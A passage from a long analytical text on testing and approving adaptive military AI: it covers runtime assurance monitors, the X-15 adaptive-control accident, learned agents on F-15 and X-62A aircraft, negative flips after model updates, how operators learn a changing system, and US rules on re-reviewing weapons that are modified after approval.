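The guidebook also describes monitors that check whether an input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change to it would alter the model's output. Their results depend on the model and its training data, so testers would need to check these monitors again after each retraining. A monitor that uses only distance and speed does not need to be rechecked when the model is retrained.

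Zheng and colleagues include a similar architecture in their 2026 research agenda. In their proposal, tests of the learning component supply the failure modes and thresholds for the monitor, and formal verification supplies its safety constraints. The monitor therefore doesn't replace testing and verification, because engineers need their results to build it.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

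Runtime assurance saved a fighter pilot in May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor repeatedly told him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun using in autumn 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

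The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so even a short delay in switching would have used up much of the remaining height. The rescue is good evidence that a monitor can take over from an incapacitated controller, although this controller was human and no learning component was involved. One success is also too few to estimate a failure rate. The task suits a monitor well, because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always the right response to an imminent crash.

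### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that flew between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had a control system that adjusted itself in flight. The system changed only a few numbers inside a fixed algorithm, an example of the mildest degree of adaptation. These numbers, called gains, set how far the control surfaces moved to counter an unwanted rotation.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised each gain until the controls were about to oscillate, and was designed to keep the gain at that level. It therefore needed neither air measurements nor accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, where conditions varied most. They otherwise rated the two systems similarly.

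A simple model shows why a high gain is dangerous. Suppose b is the effectiveness of the control surface and g is the gain, and each correction changes the remaining error like this:

new error = (1 − gb) × old error

With g = 0.5 and b = 1, each correction halves the error. If the aircraft enters thicker air and b rises to 5, the same gain multiplies the error by −1.5, so each correction overshoots by more than the last and the aircraft swings back and forth more and more widely.

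On the X-15, the gains rose to their maximum at high altitude, where the control surfaces had little effect. The gains should have fallen quickly during re-entry, but slack in the mechanical controls delayed the drop. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillations that the system used to set the gain, so that it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

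Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the fatal flight of 15 November 1967 in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in an experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment. Nearly four minutes after launch, the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported a spin.

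The aircraft came out of the spin after 29 seconds. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up after another 17 seconds, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

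In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) trace the emergency to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. The adaptive system did not start the emergency, but they conclude that the oscillation it caused produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted the mission when they saw clear signs of malfunction.

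Turning off the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation, but this fallback depended on the pilot. The procedure required Adams to turn the system off when he switched to manual control, and the evidence suggests that he forgot under an extremely high workload.

This was the aircraft's 65th flight. By the formula in the previous section, 64 flights without a loss would support only a claim that the loss rate was below about 1 in 22. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the circumstances of the flight in a detailed simulation and proposed an adaptive controller that is provably correct, at least for the mathematical model of the aircraft.

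### Neural networks on the F-15 and learned agents on the X-62A

In 2006, NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a modified F-15. The network changed the aircraft's control gains while engineers simulated damage and failures. Adaptation helped when they made the aircraft less stable, but brought little or no improvement when they simulated control-surface failures.

John Bosworth's summary for NASA reports that the network's weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning. The safety system disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs. These disengagements tested whether the system could switch the network off, but not whether it could catch a network that had learned something dangerous.

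When part of the tail was frozen, adaptation made the aircraft prone to oscillations in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other. Bosworth linked this to the pilot and the network adapting at the same time. NASA then developed an improved controller that performed significantly better in flight. Tests with a pilot who never changed technique would have missed the oscillations. A combat system also faces an opponent who adapts.

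DARPA later used the X-62A, a modified F-16, to fly learned agents in mock dogfights, including against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots were on board, and the agents flew within set safety limits. Engineers changed the agents' software between flights, so the learning took place between missions rather than during them. The trials are evidence that engineers can fly new versions of a learned controller on a real fighter. They are much weaker evidence about learned decisions to use weapons, because the combat was simulated and everyone knew who the opponent was.

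### Limits on the learning itself

Besides using a monitor to restrict what a system does, engineers can restrict how it changes. The simplest way is to set a permitted range for each parameter. If an update would move a weight from 2 to 2.3 and the range ends at 2.1, the program stores 2.1. Setting a range is most useful with a proof that covers the whole range, like the one for the gull's label in the previous section. Otherwise, a permitted value may still be dangerous. The X-15's gains had a fixed maximum, but that maximum was too high for some flight conditions.

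Engineers can also limit how much the learned part may change the output. Singh and colleagues claim to guarantee "bounded authority" for their robot memory, though their proof depends on stated assumptions. Suppose the ship's frozen classifier gives a slow track 84% for "bird" and 11% for "drone", and an adaptive component may shift up to 20 percentage points from one label to another. The track then gets at least 64% for "bird" and at most 31% for "drone". The cap limits the damage from a bad update, but it also prevents the adaptive component from correcting the classifier when it is confidently wrong.

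A silent trial, often called shadow mode, runs the new version beside the old one without showing its answers to the crew. The ship picks up 240 tracks a day, or 3,600 in 15 days. If the versions disagree on 2% of them, the crew has to identify only those 72 tracks to find out which version did better. Suppose the new version is right on 50 of these and the old one on 22. The difference of 28 is more than three times the typical chance variation of about 8.5 expected if the two versions were equally accurate.

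A silent trial is safe because it has no effect on the battle, but for the same reason it can't show how operators would use the new labels or how an opponent would respond to them. Like differential testing, it also misses any mistake that both versions make.

Engineers can then release the new version to a few ships before sending it to the rest. Suppose the new version wrongly recommends firing at 1 in 500 light aircraft, and each ship encounters 48 light aircraft a day. Over five days, one ship's system would make about 0.5 of these mistakes on average, while a fleet of ten would make about 5. But the single ship's system has a 62% chance of making none, so a five-day trial without mistakes would be weak evidence that the new version is safe.

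A staged release also leaves the other nine ships with the old classifier. If 6% of tracks are new drones and the old version misses all of them, those ships will miss about 650 drones in the five days. Staging is much easier to justify when an update slightly improves a good system than when it fixes a dangerous weakness.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version of the model, is fast if the ship keeps that version on board, but crews need to know that it still works with the current radar software and signature library. If a system learns during a mission and an opponent began planting misleading data ten days ago, the last nine nightly copies could all be affected, so the ship should also keep the original tested version.

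Freezing the model after an alarm prevents further harmful changes but keeps any already made, whereas restoring an earlier version removes all changes made since then, good and bad. Neither teaches the classifier to recognize the new drone. An alarm that the data have changed may mean that learning has become dangerous, but it may also mean that the classifier needs to learn quickly.

### Why identification is different

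Runtime assurance suits physical limits because sensors can measure quantities such as position and height. A monitor can compare the quadcopter's position with a map, or enforce a height limit on firing like the one in the previous section. The height limit would protect an airliner at cruising height, but not a light aircraft flying as low as the drones.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused mainly on vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible, including reaching checkpoints, avoiding restricted regions and staying within the remaining budget. A similar monitor could reject a command that would leave the quadcopter without enough battery to return to the ship. This extension is useful, but it only adds conditions that a monitor can calculate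 from measurements and a map.

A monitor cannot look up on a map whether a track is hostile. Zheng and colleagues point out that perception alone cannot remove all uncertainty about how sensor data correspond to concepts in an open environment. To check the classifier's identification, a monitor would have to make its own identification of the track, so it would have the same difficulty. Radio transponders help identify civilian aircraft, but they can be switched off, break or send false information.

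A second classifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose the first labels 40 of the 2,000 light aircraft as drones, or 2%. If the second has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1 light aircraft in 2,500. If it repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong on 1 in 100. Shared mistakes are likely when both classifiers use the same radar and similar training data.

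Requiring the two classifiers to agree would also make the ship miss more drones. If each recognizes 79% of drones and their misses are independent, both recognize only 62%. The ship would fire at fewer light aircraft, so whether the second classifier makes it safer depends on whether firing at a light aircraft is worse than missing a drone.

### Why no default is always safe

The quadcopter can hover when its program fails, but a ship under attack may have no similarly safe option. Holding fire could let a drone kill members of the ship's crew, while firing could kill the people in a light aircraft.

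Suppose a track is either a drone or a light aircraft, because a camera has ruled out a bird. Firing at a light aircraft kills four people, and firing at a drone always stops it. F is the number of deaths from wrongly firing, and H is the expected number from wrongly holding fire. If all deaths count equally, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when the probability of a drone is above

F ÷ (F + H)

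The costs in this table are invented:

| Situation | Expected deaths if the ship ignores a real drone | Probability above which firing costs fewer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observation drone | 0.1 | 98% |
| Armed drone, other defences working | 2 | 67% |
| Armed drone, no other defences left | 16 | 20% |

Now suppose the classifier labels the track a drone. In the original test, it correctly labelled 790 drones and, in this example, mislabelled 40 light aircraft as drones. The probability that the label is right is therefore 790 ÷ 830, or 95%. If a drone would be armed and the other defences are working, holding fire leads to 1.9 expected deaths and firing leads to 0.2.

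If drones then become a twentieth as common while the light aircraft keep flying, the classifier will correctly label about 40 drones for every 40 light aircraft that it mislabels, so the same label is now right only half the time. Holding fire now leads to one expected death and firing leads to two, so holding fire is better, even though the classifier has not changed. If the ship's other defences have run out, however, holding fire leads to eight expected deaths, and firing is better again.

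No fixed default suits both of the last two cases, since holding fire would be wrong in the last and firing would be wrong in the one before it. The choice is even harder when a monitor has just found that the classifier is unreliable, because nobody knows the probability. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, neither firing nor holding fire is better across the whole range for an armed drone.

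Retraining the model with higher penalties for missed drones doesn't solve this. In an example from the Department of Defense guidebook, developers penalize a chemical-attack detector so heavily for missed attacks that it may give too many false alarms to be useful on real missions. Even well-chosen penalties would suit only one of the situations in the table, and a ship can move from one to another within minutes. Counting all deaths equally is also a choice that commanders or the law may reject.

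According to the guidebook, reviewers of a US autonomous weapon must verify that it completes an engagement within the time the commander intended, obtains further orders or terminates the engagement. Asking for orders can avoid a bad automatic default, but only if there is enough time. The latest point at which the system can ask is another switching boundary:

handover distance = speed × (decision time + interceptor flight time) + minimum safe distance

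If a person needs 40 seconds to respond and the interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach the target, the system must prompt the person at least 50 seconds before the target reaches the minimum safe distance from the ship. If that distance is 1,000 metres, a drone flying at 50 metres per second must be at least 3,500 metres away at the time of the prompt, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second must be at least 16,000 metres away. If the radar first detects the missile at 15,000 metres, the person won't have enough time to respond, so someone must have chosen the system's default response before the missile appeared.

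When there is more time, the ship can use a nonlethal fallback that does less harm if the identification is wrong, such as turning away, sending a radio warning or pointing a camera at the track. These actions can gain time and information, but they may not stop an armed drone, so the ship still needs a rule for when they fail.

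## What operators can know about a system that changes

Asking a person to decide is useful only if they know when to doubt the system. Operators rarely have time to check every label, so they learn from experience where the system tends to fail and check those cases. For example, the ship's crew might know that the classifier often mistakes low-flying drones near surf for birds, and point a camera at every "bird" there. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that people's reliance on a model depends strongly on its accuracy and their own history with it.

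The Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024), requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behaviour. An update can make these results out of date too, even if it improves the classifier's score.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Supervision can fail even when the software does not change. In March 2003, a Patriot system mistook a friendly British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, and in early April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Machine learning did not cause either loss, because the Patriot classified targets by fixed criteria that people had written.

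To catch such an error, a crew has to know that a friendly aircraft can meet the criteria for a missile, and it needs other evidence about the track and time to use it. The Royal Air Force inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot crews' training emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system, and did little to prepare them for false alarms. A crew trained this way has little reason to question a label in the short time before it must fire.

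Once investigators find that a system with fixed software confuses two kinds of object, they can warn every crew that uses the same version, and the warning remains valid until engineers change the software.

### How a better classifier can make a worse team

Suppose engineers retrain the ship's classifier and its accuracy on the 10,000 test tracks rises from 95% to 96%. The new version corrects 400 of the old version's 500 errors but introduces 300 negative flips, which are tracks that only the old version got right. The new version therefore makes 400 errors, and the crew expects only the 100 that the old version also made.

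Suppose also that the crew catches 90% of errors in the areas where it knows the classifier is weak, and none elsewhere:

| | Classifier's errors | Errors the crew catches | Errors left | Accuracy of classifier and crew together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 500 | 450 | 50 | 99.5% |
| New version, crew relies on old experience | 400 | 90 | 310 | 96.9% |
| New version, crew has learned its weaknesses | 400 | 360 | 40 | 99.6% |

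The update helps slightly in the end, but until the crew learns where the new version fails, six times as many errors get through as before.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found this effect in an experiment. Paid online workers played a game judging whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also pay for a perfect answer and break even. Accepting all the advice would earn nothing on average, so they could make money only by learning where the program failed, for example on blue squares.

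After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the program's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, it still failed on the same kind of object or on a narrower group, such as small blue squares. For others, it failed on objects it had previously judged correctly. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate program, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Updates that introduced no new errors improved performance.

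The loss can be large because of how the payments were set. A worker who knew exactly where the old program failed would earn 3.2 cents per object. If the new program failed only on other objects and the worker didn't adjust, the worker would earn only 0.2 cents per object, even though the program had improved.

The workers were not trained operators, and the game was much simpler than air defence. But they also got a score after every decision, which a ship's crew usually doesn't. With 240 tracks a day, the new classifier would make about seven of its new errors daily. If the crew can confirm only one track in fifty, it will discover about one of these errors a week.

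### Whether users notice an update

Operators might relearn faster if they could tell from the system's behaviour that it had changed. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) describes a study in which 252 people used face-recognition software to look for matches to American Civil War portraits. Each person completed eight searches, and the software randomly used an old or a new model for each. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed.

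Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not. Yet the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches per search and the new one only 20, and participants could see these counts when they compared searches. But most searches used a different portrait, which made it harder to tell a change in the model from a change in the task.

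The new model was also much better at finding and ranking matches, but people using it did only slightly better. They recognized 62.6% of the true matches in their search results, compared with 56.1% with the old model, and their rate of false matches did not improve. These percentages leave out matches that a model failed to retrieve, so the new model probably helped more than they suggest.

Mohanty and colleagues then gave ten experienced users of a real photo-identification site a button for switching between the models. The users knew that one model was new, but not how it differed. After two weeks, they had formed conflicting theories. Some thought the new model was better at matching facial features, while another thought the old one considered a wider range of them. One user believed the old model was slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results. Telling operators only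 that a new version has been installed may therefore leave each of them with a different wrong idea of what has changed.

Operators' reports of their trust may not reveal the problem either. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that when an update changed a model's explanations, people followed its recommendations about as often as before, though their trust and satisfaction could change. To learn how an update affects supervision, testers need to observe how operators use the updated system.

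### Training for fewer negative flips

Engineers can also try to make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

For the ship's update, it is 9,200 ÷ 9,500, or 96.8%. This is close to the 96% we would expect if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. The update's 300 negative flips are only about a fifth fewer than the 380 we would expect in that case.

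Ordinary retraining does not aim for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were better overall, but they got only 40% to 76% of the cases the old ones had got right. This was a severe test, since a model trained on 200 examples may get many cases right by luck.

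Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss that training minimizes:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

With λ = 1, errors on cases that the old version got right count twice as much as other errors. Raising λ makes updates more compatible. In tests, accuracy fell little at first, but high compatibility could reduce it considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, and the gains vary widely between users. On a ship, a classifier adapted this way could label the same track differently after a change of watch.

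Adding a new class is particularly likely to cause negative flips. Suppose engineers add the label "balloon" to the ship's classifier. A gull that used to score slightly higher for "bird" than for "drone" may now score highest for "balloon". *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a bonus to the scores of new classes during training. The gull's "bird" score then has to exceed its "balloon" score by more than the bonus. Removing the bonus after training leaves "bird" with a wider lead over "balloon". Because the bonus can make the model worse at learning the new class, the method also trains the model to copy correct answers from the old version and from a new model trained without the bonus.

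In their ImageNet test with a small network, an ordinary update caused negative flips on 9.15% of test images. Their method reduced this to 6.09%, while the overall error rate stayed at about 33%. A variant reduced it further to 6.02%, but its overall error rate was 34.1%. Even the better methods left many new mistakes. The experiment did not measure whether people worked better with the updated models.

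Averaging the answers of several models also reduces negative flips, but the ship's computer would have to run all of them. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), other methods keep the old version's predictions and choose between the old and new answer for each case. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes earlier work that reduces flips by interpolating between the old and new parameters. This could take less computing, because the ship would run only the interpolated model.

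Some negative flips are unavoidable when the world has changed. Without propeller measurements, the ship's classifier can catch the new, slow drones only by also raising false alarms on gulls it used to label correctly. A strict limit on negative flips would therefore leave those drones labelled as birds.

Engineers might instead warn the crew when the new version has probably made a mistake that the old one would have avoided. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available while a model answers can predict such mistakes, and found none that works universally. A radar classifier's new mistakes might be easier to predict, but developers would have to show this before crews relied on the warnings.

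### When every ship has a different version

If engineers retrain the classifier ashore, they can send the same version to every ship. But if the classifier learns during a mission, each ship can end up with its own version, because each ship meets different aircraft, weather and opponents. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor who enters identical symptoms at two hospitals could get two different diagnoses from the same product, because each hospital updated its copy on local patients. The paper's argument is conceptual, not experimental.

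Suppose the systems on two ships start with an average drone speed of 50 metres per second and an expected range of 10 metres per second either side of the average. One ship then meets 69 drones flying at 20, which lowers its average to about 35, while the other meets none. A drone flying at 30 is now within the first ship's expected range but outside the second's, and the reverse is true for a drone flying at 48. What an operator learned on one ship may therefore be wrong on the other.

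The two ships' classifiers can disagree even if they are equally accurate. If each is 96% accurate and they never err on the same track, they disagree on 8% of tracks. When both ships observe the same aircraft, their commanders may receive conflicting labels without knowing which version is more reliable in that area.

Training operators also becomes harder. Ten ships whose systems each update every night produce 300 versions in a month, and a simulator ashore can't prepare crews for versions that don't exist yet. Instructors could teach the learning rule and its limits, but operators would still have to discover each version's weaknesses at sea. Warnings also become less useful, since an error on one ship may not occur on another.

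### Reconstructing a version after an accident

After an accident with fixed software, investigators can run the same program on the recorded data. But if a classifier updates itself every minute, the version that mislabelled an airliner may have existed for only one minute. Without a suitable log, investigators could examine only a later version.

The simplest log saves a complete copy of the model after every update. A classifier with 5 million parameters, stored at 4 bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes, so saving one copy a minute produces about 29 gigabytes a day. A ship could store that much, but a missile would lose its log on impact unless it transmitted the data first. That would require a continuous link of about 2.7 megabits per second, which an opponent may be jamming.

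A smaller log could store the starting version and all the data the system learned from, so that investigators could repeat the learning. But DoD warns that training can produce different models from the same inputs, and Hatherley notes that even the order of the data can matter. The log must therefore also record that order, any random numbers used in training, and the exact software and hardware. It should include a digital fingerprint of each version, which is a short code calculated from all its parameters. If the rebuilt model has the same fingerprint, investigators can be confident that they have the right version.

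They also need the original sensor measurements, the label and confidence on the operator's screen, and the operator's response. They can then run the same track through the last approved version. If that version labels the airliner correctly, learning in service probably introduced the error. If it makes the same mistake, the system already had the weakness when it was approved. When the weakness arose can also matter for legal responsibility.

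The manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often models are trained, and to track changes through data and model versioning. It does not specify how often a fielded system must save its parameters. It also excludes reinforcement learning until test methods mature, so it does not yet cover a jammer that learns by trial and error.

### Notices, change summaries and slower updates

Hatherley proposes "update cards" that describe changes in a model's performance, training data and known limitations after each update. The ship's operators might learn from a useful card that the new version catches more slow drones but mislabels more light aircraft below 300 metres. He warns that the cards may be too general to explain a particular answer, may overload users, and would be impractical for a system that changes every other day. Explanations that compare the old and new versions' answers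 could be more specific, but he expects them to be approximate, and they could make users overconfident.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a versioned specification of the conditions under which a component should work, and revising it along with the model and its training data. The ship's software could use this specification to mark a label as doubtful when a track falls outside those conditions. The crew would then not have to remember every card, but the software would not catch errors under conditions that the engineers wrongly believed were safe.

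Updating a system less often gives crews more time to learn how it behaves. If a crew needs five days to adjust to each update, it works with outdated expectations a third of the time when updates arrive every 15 days, and a twelfth of the time when they arrive every 60 days. But waiting 60 days between updates could leave a dangerous weakness in place that long. Engineers could release urgent corrections at once and group minor improvements into less frequent updates.

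The silent trial from the previous section could provide better training material than a written summary. Before the new version goes into use, the crew could study recordings of the 22 negative flips that the trial revealed in 15 days. None of these studies tested such training on military crews, so its benefit is unknown. The training would also be much less useful with nightly updates, because a one-day trial would reveal only one or two negative flips.

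## Rules for weapons that change after approval

Engineers can retrain a classifier in half a day, but officials then have to decide whether their approval of the old version covers the new one. Few rules give a direct answer, and most call for a new review after a "substantial" or "material" change without defining either word. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, under which a change too small to require new approval can still require testing.

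### When a modified weapon needs a new senior review

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles such as the Navy's mine-hunting drones and the ship's camera quadcopter.

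Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They must be sufficiently confident that it will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures, so recordings of an opponent who never reacts would be poor evidence.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to put it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Only the first of these changes concerns the software, so a weapon with a frozen model can also need a new approval.

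Suppose the navy puts the ship's classifier in an armed drone that hunts other drones without supervision. The directive gives no worked examples, but its criteria suggest these answers:

| Change | Criterion | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more tracks of the same kinds | Algorithms | Unclear |
| Patrolling a different sea | Operating environments | Yes, if the approval did not cover such conditions |
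| The opponent starts flying drones at a gull's speed | Countermeasures | Yes, if this differs substantially from what reviewers expected |
| Adding crewed helicopters as targets | Targets | Almost certainly |
| Turning on learning during a mission | Algorithms | Probably, because the update rule is new |

Retraining is the hardest case. The directive does not define "algorithm", but the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines it as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. Under that definition, retraining the same network on new tracks produces a new model from the same algorithm, so retraining alone might never require a senior review, however many labels it changed. But the definition applies only within the manual, and reviewers could decide that the directive's "system algorithms"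 include the trained model.

The directive is clearer about gradual change, because its baseline for judging a modified weapon is the version that officials approved, not the most recent one. If each of 20 updates changes the labels of 1% of tracks, no single update looks substantial, but the last version could differ from the approved one on up to 20% of tracks.

The ship's system would not need the senior review. If it only recommends targets, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. If it fires by itself, it would still fall under the directive's exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases from sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. The directive also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which probably includes many jammers.

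Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement approval, testing and legal review. For other weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. That waiver does not cover the testing requirements in Section 3 of the directive.

### What Section 3 requires after a change

Section 3 requires testers to confirm that AI-enabled weapons can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

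After initial operational testing, any further change must be appropriately verified and tested to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how this is done. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The owner must also monitor the system and its surroundings for changes that require more testing, so the change detection described earlier is part of the approval rules.

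The amount of retesting depends partly on whether the weapon has a new "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. This could mean modes such as searching, tracking and engaging, which retraining a classifier does not change. But a list of all the classifier's parameters is also a vector that reflects its status, and if that counts, every update creates a new state that may need tailored tests. The directive does not specify which meaning applies.

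Section 3 does not mention weapons that learn during a mission, though its phrase "any further changes" is broad enough to cover such learning. A classifier that updates itself every minute changes 1,440 times a day, too often for testers to examine each version. They could comply only by examining the learning rule and its limits in advance, or by treating all permitted versions as one system.

### Triggers written by each programme

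Manual 5000.101, which covers machine learning and other adaptive algorithms, leaves much of the decision about retesting to individual programmes. Each program manager must write criteria for when a fielded system needs new operational tests. Test plans must identify how the system's performance is changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests. Testers must also characterize unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system learns from the data it receives in use.

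Separate criteria make sense, because a change that is harmless in a mine detector could be dangerous in an air-defence system. But a programme manager is responsible for delivering the system on time, and so has a reason to set the threshold high. The operational test office can counter this by reviewing plans for the programmes it oversees, though it now has far fewer staff.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning. A jammer that learns by trial and error in flight could therefore fall outside the manual and also be exempt from the directive's senior review. Electronic warfare has the strongest case for on-board learning, but the manual and the directive may give it the least specific oversight. Section 3 would still apply if the jammer counts as an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

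All these triggers depend on somebody watching the system after it enters service. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether their projects would be monitored continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and includes tools as well as weapons, and some projects were at an early stage, but it suggests that some developers had not planned how to find out when new tests were due.

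Outsiders cannot see how reviewers interpret "substantially." In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). The department was still largely silent on the subject in 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

### The revision ordered in June 2026

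On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy, which dates from 2012, had never had a fixed revision cycle. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing.

The order also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that its forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The rule would bar a vendor from sending a retrained model to a ship without that approval. Read literally, it also covers an opponent who poisons a system that learns in service, although that may not have been the intent. The order does not define a material modification.

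A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such accidents, because the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries after an accident. He asked how the department would reduce these risks if the revision shortened testing.

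The revision was due on 3 September 2026, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest version known to the public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new autonomous weapons command on 2 December and did not mention a revised directive. This is weak evidence, because the article was about another subject and the department could have issued a restricted text.

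The Pentagon has changed its general software rules. From 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The rules are about code that AI tools write, and it is unclear whether they cover new parameters that a classifier learns.

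The same policy connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that deliver updates and requires that the pipelines themselves be authorized and monitored, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. So officials already approve a process for making changes as well as individual products.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth went further for counter-drone weapons in a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. Once a weapon passes a safety review, the armed services may review the same "system, configuration and use case" again only if a material change introduces a new risk, according to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

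Whether the rule applies to a retrained model could depend on what "configuration" means. If new parameters make a new configuration, the services may review the weapon again. If the term covers only the hardware and the main software release, they first have to show that retraining was a material change that created a new risk. That may be impossible without the tests that a new review would provide.

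Suppose a retrained classifier is more accurate overall but has started to label one type of light aircraft as a drone. The accuracy score gives no reason for a new review, and without one, testers may not look for the new mistake. However, the rule limits only weapons safety reviews, so testers can still run routine tests of an updated classifier, which could reveal the new risk. The directive's testing requirements also still apply.

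The memo would also affect updates by requiring approvers to use another service's relevant approvals and test results to speed up comparable decisions. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals, ExecutiveGov reports. A time-limited approval would suit a classifier that engineers retrain often, because the approval would expire unless someone renewed it.

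The memo also discourages officials from rejecting applications. They must treat delay as an operational risk, explain every rejection in writing and send the explanation to the counter-drone task force. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the applicant must notify Hegseth's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also keep a shared collection of hazard assessments. This could save the services from repeating work, but officials could also use an assessment of one version to approve a later version that behaves differently.

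Hegseth issued a corrected memo dated 5 November. It removed references to a deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The reported corrections do not affect the rule on repeated safety reviews.

### Is retesting worth the delay?

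The case against retesting every update is that an outdated system is dangerous too. Hegseth wrote in the memo that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". If approval takes longer than the opponent needs to change its drones, the ship always carries a classifier trained on the previous drones. The argument for retesting is that officials approved a particular behaviour, so their approval does not cover a version whose behaviour nobody has checked.

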